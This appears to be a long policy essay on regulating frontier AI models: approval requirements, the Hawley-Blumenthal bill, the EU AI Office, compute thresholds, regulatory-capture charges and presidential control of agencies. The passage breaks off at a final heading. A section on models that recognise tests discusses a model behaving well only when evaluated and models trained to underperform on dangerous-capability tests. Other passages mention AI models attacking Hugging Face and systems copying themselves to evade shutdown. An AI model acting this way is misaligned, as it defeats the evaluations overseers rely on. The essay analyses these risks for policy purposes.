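The biggest change since June is that the government could intervene before a model reaches customers, and even before training finishes. Amodei still does not specify whether a developer would have to wait for permission. This matters most when the agency is overloaded, because a backlog would delay safe models if developers needed permission and let dangerous ones through if they didn't, as automatic approval could under the 1938 drug law.

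Amodei wants a well-defined process, to avoid arbitrary decisions. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland still supports the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

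Amodei writes that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Sacks's complaint that approval would replace product liability therefore does not apply to this proposal.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would not require the model to pass the tests, so the developer could still legally sell a model that failed all of them.

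The programme is meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The bill could therefore be a first step towards an approval requirement.

The minimum fine for breaking the rules would be $1 million a day. Over a year, that would come to about 0.7% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion. The department could demand a company's model weights and training data, and some companies might rather pay the fine than hand them over.

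The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the Senate referred it to a committee. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that its sponsors were pressing for a vote. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats then take control of both houses, but Trump could veto a new version.

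Other proposals would give the government power to stop a model. A House bill from July would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that included a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### The EU AI Office

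Europe already has a regulator with such powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies with the most advanced models must also take measures against risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

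European law does not require approval before release either. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for an answer. The AI Office can act on its own evaluation, unlike the agency in the most restrictive version of Anthropic's framework.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff. If five developers each released a frontier model every three months, the unit would have less than two staff-years for each model. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained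 that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### Earlier plans for approval

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, made an influential case for regulation. It identified three problems: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread quickly to others. It called for safety standards, registration and reporting to government by developers, and a way to enforce the standards. It considered licensing as one option.

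*Certified Safe* (2024) outlines how licensing might work, based on the FAA's certification of aircraft. Before training, a developer would describe the planned model, predict how its capabilities would develop, and obtain permission to start. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would design an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would specify where the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to stay in place.

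This is a true approval requirement, and it is much more intrusive than Anthropic's framework because the regulator has to decide whether to allow a model that does not exist yet. The plan depends on someone knowing which requirements to list, and *Certified Safe* counts this among its main unsolved problems.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied FDA deadlines, was more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argued that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody knows the probabilities of many harms, risks can spread from one system to another, and many parties build and adapt each model. They thought better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these difficulties.

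### Drugs, aircraft and AI models

| | Drug | Aircraft | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | Same active ingredient in every dose | Fixed design, with changes subject to approval | Developers and users keep changing how it behaves |
| Agreed test | Controlled trials | Detailed engineering standards | None for most catastrophic risks |
| Known failure modes | Many, with some surprises | Many, from decades of crash investigations | Few |
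| Ability to recall | Good, but doses already taken are lost | Good, because the FAA can ground a fleet | Good on the developer's servers, none for released weights |
| Risk before release | Mostly to trial volunteers | Mostly to test crews | Possibly to the public |

A developer can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by connecting it to new tools or weakening the filters that block dangerous requests. The law would have to define which changes need a new review. If it included every change, developers would need reviews every week, but if it included too few, a model could change after testing as much as Boeing's MCAS software did. Anthropic proposes requiring developers to publish new test results when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or they materially weaken its safeguards. This is sensible, but the developer would be the first to judge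 what counts as material.

The lack of an agreed test is a deeper problem. The FAA requires the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Test flights can't cover a billion hours, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail, then calculate how often a part and all its backups would fail together. They can't do a similar calculation for an AI model because a neural network does not have separate parts with known failure rates.

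The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an illustration, that a regulator might have to let each company run about a 1% risk per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the limit in aviation, and the outcome would be far worse. Even that limit would depend on the opinions of outside assessors, and companies would lobby them to give low estimates.

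Tests of particular safeguards are easier to run, but they can only rule out fairly common failures. If a model refuses 3,000 out of 3,000 dangerous requests, a tester can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests. If criminals make a million such requests, up to 1,000 could still succeed. Criminals may also think of kinds of requests that the tester didn't try.

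Drug trials can detect harms that nobody predicted, because doctors watch the volunteers for any change in their health. Most AI tests check for a particular capability. For example, a test of whether a model can design a pathogen does not show whether it would sabotage its developer's research. The nearest equivalent to a drug trial would be to release the model to a small group of users first and monitor everything it did.

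### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty, which drug testing lacks, is that an AI model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, found that it showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor did.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. A thousand tests would produce about 2 violations rather than 20. The tester could not correct for this undercount without knowing how often the model had recognised the test. The undercount would occur even if the model did not intend to deceive anybody.

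Volkswagen deliberately caused a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests. Researchers exposed the trick by measuring emissions on the road. An AI regulator could likewise study records of a model's ordinary work, which is a good reason to have evaluators inside the company. But by the time enough records had accumulated, the model would already have had many chances to do harm.

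A company could also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. AI Futures Project thinks regulators could detect this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested task and seeing whether its score jumps. Regulators would need deep access to the model to do this.

### Danger before release

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a research environment, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have prevented the attack. Developers also use new models internally, often to write code and do research, and someone could steal a model's weights before the model went on sale.

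The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not cover internal use, because it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. Anthropic's June framework addresses internal use mainly through the six-monthly risk reports, which would leave a developer plenty of time to train a model and put it to work between reports. Amodei's November proposal for an assessment before each internal deployment is a clear improvement.

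Regulating internal use has its own drawbacks. The regulator would need to see commercially valuable research, which would make it a tempting target for spies. Regulation might also delay safety research, since researchers often need access to a dangerous model to learn how to make it safer. An exemption for safety research would help, but companies could abuse it, because much research makes models both safer and more capable.

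### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026, the day after a government order, according to the Miami Herald. It could not have done so if it had released the models' weights.

Regulators should therefore demand more evidence before allowing a developer to release a model's weights. Suppose that delaying a model for a year to test it would cost the public $10 billion in lost benefits, and that a hidden flaw would do $90 billion of damage if copies were widespread. By the break-even formula for drug approval, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is more than 10%. If the developer could switch the model off after $10 billion of damage, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance were more than 50%.

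The regulator would also need to test what the model could do after users had removed its safeguards. This test could be very hard for a capable open model to pass, which would hurt the researchers and small companies that rely on downloadable models. Switching off a hosted model also has limits, since it would not stop an epidemic that had already started or an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere.

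### Compute thresholds that age

A compute threshold is attractive because developers can count operations before they start training, but it goes out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* reports that the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At a fourfold rate, it would grow from Anthropic's 10²⁵ threshold to the Senate bill's 10²⁶ in only about 20 months.

Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, a dangerous model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below Anthropic's threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss new dangerous models even as it covers more harmless ones. It also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

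Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and perhaps replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. A capability threshold would be more accurate, but developers would not know for certain whether the rules applied until they had trained and tested the model. Legislators could use computation to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which need further restrictions. The Senate bill would make any change slow, because Congress would have to pass a resolution approving each new definition.

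### How much time a delay buys

A delay gives researchers time to find flaws and everyone else time to prepare. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development because society may need this time. Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

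Anthropic's voluntary measures so far would delay dangerous capabilities much less. Lifland reports that postponing training of its next model by six weeks would push back those capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the AI Futures Project's simulation probably underestimates this effect slightly. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, and the company can use any discoveries once training starts.

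According to Stanton, Anthropic wanted the training delay to provide time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as well as to slow progress. If Anthropic makes those improvements, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it.

A waiting period before a new model can help with AI research should have more effect. The AI Futures Project estimates the median delay to two milestones.

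| Waiting period for each new model | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) similarly estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. It says the delays would not be longer because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The paper also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its results do not independently confirm Lifland's.

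If these estimates are right, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months.

A big advantage of a waiting period over an approval requirement is that the developer can sell the new model during the wait, so patients and businesses that would benefit from it lose much less. The disadvantage is that the public may be using a model before its developer trusts it with research. An approval requirement would delay sales, but it would not stop a company from using the model to build a better one unless the requirement also covered internal use.

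Both measures could help Chinese developers catch up. Amodei would respond with tighter controls on chip exports and better security against theft. The AI Futures Project points out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Competition from China is a weaker objection to a delay of a few months, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

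### Making society harder to damage

A government could instead focus on limiting the damage a dangerous model can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. That would leave time to reform institutions and strengthen defences.

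Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Hospitals could stockpile respirators, and software companies could fix flaws faster. These defences work whether the threat comes from an approved model, a stolen one, a Chinese one or something other than AI. They also do not require officials to predict what a new model will do.

Anthropic devotes half of its framework to resilience, but regards it as an addition to regulation, mainly because the defences take years to build. It wants the government's cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each in less than a week. Until the defences are ready, holding back a model may be the only protection.

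Suppose that 60% of the expected harm from AI comes from models that an approval requirement would cover, and that the requirement would halve that harm. It would reduce total harm by 30%. If resilience halved the harm from every model, it would reduce total harm by 50%, and the two together would reduce it by 65%. Approval would then add only 15 percentage points to the reduction instead of 30, so good resilience would make a slow or expensive approval system harder to justify.

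This reasoning applies best to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the defences are already familiar. Anthropic admits that plans for withstanding a loss of control are much less developed. Possible measures include detecting AI systems that act outside their developers' control and shutting them down. If a system evades those measures, there may be no second chance. The case for checking a model before anyone uses it is therefore strongest for loss of control, which is also the risk that current tests are least able to measure.

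## Whether AI companies are seeking rules that protect them from rivals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress, calls for new agency*. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such systems, including OpenAI. OpenAI already had the best-known AI product and would probably have found it easier than a newcomer to get a licence. Since then, critics have suspected AI companies of wanting regulation to protect them from rivals.

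Altman has changed position since then. Two years later, he told the Senate that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, according to VandeHei and Allen, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that companies be required to prove their safeguards before each new step in capability. By then, critics were making the accusation mostly against Anthropic.

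### The critics and their remedies

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote in 2025 that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in the Washington Examiner. In Yandle's terms, he was accusing the company of being a bootlegger (seeking rules for its own gain) posing as a Baptist (seeking them on moral grounds). In November 2026 Sacks extended his complaint about fixed costs to small custom models, since a business that adapts dozens of them might have to pay those costs for each one.

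Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, made a related case in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. He thinks the best evidence is that Amodei wants the government to mediate talks between rival companies about how fast to advance, because competition law might otherwise forbid the talks. Erickson also complained that Amodei's September essay omitted product liability, which Amodei's November proposals would keep.

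On the left, Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic by making rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already has.

These critics want very different remedies. Sacks and Erickson would both rely on liability. Erickson prefers it to audits because an audit costs a start-up as much as a very large company, whereas liability depends on what a product does. Karpf wants the government to design and enforce the rules, and cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more. Noah also wants regulation that the companies have not designed. A tough federal agency might satisfy Karpf and Noah, but Sacks would strongly oppose it.

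### A $25 million compliance bill

If tests, audits and reports cost every developer $25 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on them, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.05%. If both make a profit of 20% of revenue, the cost would cut the smaller company's profit by 25% and the larger one's by 0.25%. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which works out to $25 million in a little over three hours.

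Sacks is therefore right that a fixed cost favours large companies. Amodei replies, in Kahn's account, that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Under Anthropic's June framework, the company earning $500 million would pay nothing unless it also spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In that case, $25 million would add at most 2.5% to its research costs, which is unlikely to decide whether it enters the market.

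Sacks also objects to the framework's compute threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts it at about a hundredth of the computation used to train leading models. If training computation grows fourfold a year, the leading developers passed the threshold more than three years ago. If Congress used the threshold alone, it would cover many developers far from the frontier, so small firms now depend mainly on the company-size test for protection. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a higher compute threshold but no company-size test.

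### Companies that grow into the rules

An exemption protects a company only while it stays small. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it has to pay the whole $25 million, and at a 20% profit margin it needs another $125 million in sales to recover it. A company that expects to grow slowly might prefer to stay under the line or sell itself to a larger rival. A fast-growing company would hardly notice the charge. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, and at that pace a company would go from $500 million to $625 million in about a month.

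More companies will cross a fixed threshold every year. A developer that earns $100 million today and doubles its revenue annually will cross it in less than two and a half years. If legislators never raise the thresholds, rules meant for a handful of very large companies could cover dozens of medium-sized ones.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers rather than individual models. This would address Sacks's worry about custom models, since a small firm could customize 40 models without becoming a large developer. But it would also exempt a small company that built something dangerous.

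Developers who release their models' weights face a different problem. Erickson thinks Meta is the competitor most exposed to an approval process, because of its open models. Meta can easily afford $25 million a year, roughly what it spends on federal lobbying. But it could be hurt by a standard that no open-weight developer can meet at any price, such as being able to switch a model off after release. Such a rule might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also rid Anthropic and OpenAI of competitors whose models anyone can download.

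Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. That doesn't settle how much room the rules should leave, and the accusation of protectionism will be hardest to dismiss when someone has to write the standard.

### What Anthropic would gain

The proposed rules would bind the companies asking for them, as defenders point out, but this is a weak defence if the rules cost those companies little. Anthropic could recover $25 million in costs with $125 million in extra sales, which is less than 0.2% of its current annual revenue.

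A power to block releases is harder to explain as protection from rivals than compliance rules are. If a blocked model cost Anthropic 5% of one quarter's revenue, the company would lose $850 million, as much as 34 years of compliance costs. A company that wanted only protection would ask for this power if it expected the government to use it mainly on others. Anthropic has little reason to expect that, because it had to disable two of its own models after a government order in June.

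A waiting period would also hurt the leaders most. Erickson reports that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only the leaders had to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research, the followers could narrow the gap. So an agreement among leading companies to slow down would protect them from competition only if it also slowed their followers.

Karpf's version of the charge is harder to answer, because a rule that copies Anthropic's existing practices would cost Anthropic almost nothing. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer similarly said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend the money too.

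But if the practices make models safer, the public may want competitors to adopt them too. The Economic Security Project took this view of Altman's more recent call for an international body to set standards for AI safety tests. It conceded that "the CEO proposing the referee also owns a team" but still thought the instinct was right. Sacks invests in start-ups, and lighter rules suit such investors, but his motives don't settle the question either.

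Seeking this kind of protection would also be unusual for a technology company. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often exploited existing rules.

### What AI policy experts fear

Most of the experts in the Wei study worried instead that companies would get weak rules or none. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. Only three of the interviews included any discussion of companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

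The researchers also asked how companies were influencing policy.

| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Status as experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials consider. A company might tell them that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or suggest measuring safety in a way that suits its own product. Such influence leaves little evidence, because nobody has to break a rule or even ask for a favour.

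The study has limits. The sample was small, it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and the interviewees saw a list of possible channels before choosing among them. The study is also becoming dated. One expert doubted that AI companies were seeking protection, since they had not yet commercialised their products, but one such company now has revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

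### Bills that shrank

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits the experts' fears. According to *Reverse regulatory capture*, it lobbied the EU not to classify its GPT models as "high risk", a label that would have brought strict legal duties. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, said that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that exempted everything it was already selling.

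In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, which Anthropic supported, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

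New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also became weaker before it became law. The legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final version allows up to $1 million, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes.

These changes look more like Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than like an attempt to keep out start-ups. They do not prove capture, because a governor might sincerely fear driving the industry to another state. But Anthropic's amendments count against Sacks's theory, since a company that wanted regulation to keep out rivals would be unlikely to ask California for less of it.

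### Lobbyists and election money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* gives each company's federal lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026.

| Company | April to June 2026 |
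|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. But the totals cover everything a company lobbies about, and they don't show which side it took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying subjects, but that listing alone doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed them.

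Election spending is more revealing. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Much of its money comes from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs with this kind of backing aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them. By contrast, Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation.

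The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). More than 40% of that was spent supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future attacked Bores and Anthropic's side supported him, but he lost.

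Opponents of regulation in the AI industry did worse in November, when most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Their spending can still have an effect, because a state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can count bills that were never introduced.

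This spending is evidence against a common plan among AI companies to exclude rivals, since Anthropic is funding one side and OpenAI's backers are funding the other. Anthropic could still be seeking an advantage on its own.

### Telling the motives apart

A company that wants safety and one that wants protection from rivals will both praise safety rules in public, so the useful evidence comes from choices the two would make differently.

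A company's private requests can help show whether it wants rules that protect it from rivals. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If legislators published every amendment a company proposed, outsiders could check whether it had tried to tighten the rules for everyone, loosen them for itself, or make them harder for a particular competitor to meet.

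One test of a company's motives is whether its views on regulation change with its position in the market. Altman asked for licences when OpenAI was ahead and for lighter rules once it had more serious rivals. That looks self-interested, but he has since asked for limits when Anthropic is doing better. Anthropic's support for regulation would be more convincing if it continued after the company fell behind.

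A third is who should pay. In the compliance example, the two companies' programmes cost $50 million a year in total. A charge of about 0.1% of revenue would cover both, with the small company paying $0.5 million and the large one nearly $50 million. Both would undergo the same checks as before, and most of the barrier to entry would disappear. A large developer that cares mainly about safety should be willing to accept this, even though its bill would double.

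## Political control of an AI regulator

For most of the past century, Congress could make a regulator partly independent of the president by limiting the grounds on which the president could fire its leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution forbids this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its reasoning would apply to almost any agency with the power to block an AI model. So even a regulator that resisted all pressure from industry might have to do what the president wanted.

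### The old protection against dismissal

Five commissioners run the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law. Their seven-year terms end at different times, and one party can hold at most three of the seats, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The law let the president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Disagreeing with the president about a merger did not qualify, so a president who disliked the commission's decisions had to wait for commissioners' terms to end.

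The legal basis for this protection was the 1935 case *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Wilson could dismiss an Oregon postmaster without the Senate's consent, because presidents need control over the people who carry out the law for them. But when President Roosevelt dismissed an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, the Court sided with Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court and involved no executive power.

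The leaders of dozens of agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, came to have similar protection from dismissal by the president. Many safety regulators' leaders never had it. The FDA, for example, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president could always dismiss the people in charge. Frances Kelsey was working there when she held up thalidomide's approval. Reviewers like her rely more on civil service law, which makes it hard to dismiss ordinary government employees for political reasons.

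### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 she lost by six votes to three.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argued for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president. The officials who use that power are therefore the president's assistants, he wrote, and the president must be able to dismiss them at will. According to the Court, the Federal Trade Commission uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges companies in its own proceedings and sues them in federal court. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's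 Executor*.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court views an agency as exercising executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties. An agency that fined AI developers or blocked their models would be exercising that power.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, called the decision "egregiously wrong", as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The dissenters pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried that the president now controls agencies with the power to write rules and judge cases. Congress may have given them that power only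 because it thought the president would not control them.

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four the other way on the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Cook stay in the job while her case continues, because Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to answer. It also upheld the law protecting governors from dismissal without cause. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities.

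Roberts justified the exception by placing the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had set up to operate free of presidential control. Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should qualify. Her question is fair, since a president could also do great damage by manipulating decisions about AI. But an AI regulator could hardly claim the same exception, because it has no similar precedent from the country's early years.

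### What "independent" can still mean

Congress can still create a commission with several members, fixed terms, its own staff and seats for both parties. The president can dismiss the members, but the Senate has to confirm their replacements. Congress can also require that a minimum number of members be present, or that a large majority vote in favor, before the commission acts.

Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to block a model. A president with a grudge against a developer would need at least one vote from the other party to block its model. If the president dismissed the two members from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC, the remaining three could not block anything. The four-vote rule would therefore protect companies from a vindictive president, but not the public from a president who wanted no regulation.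 If developers instead needed four votes to release a model, the same two dismissals would halt every new release.

A body that only investigates might keep its members' legal protection from being dismissed at will by the president. The Court contrasted the power to sue, which it considers executive, with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An AI accident board modelled on the NTSB, with no authority to issue orders, could reasonably argue that its members qualify for this protection, though no court has yet tested the argument.

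It is also unclear how the ruling affects ordinary staff. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it could give the president direct control of virtually all federal employees, because the Court mentioned no exception for civil service protections. That would change safety regulation more than commissioners losing their protection from dismissal. Kelsey held up thalidomide for a year, and an official who feared being fired for annoying the White House would find it much harder to do the same to a politically favoured product.

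### How the government restricted new models in 2026

The administration was already influencing who could use new AI models before the Court ruled. In April, Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities. Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

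Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing or approval system.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026)). The order included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

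A senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities in Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust and triggered the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had also raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic obeyed the order but said its rationale was wrong (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

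OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners it had identified to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but it did not publish it.

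### Whether this amounts to licensing

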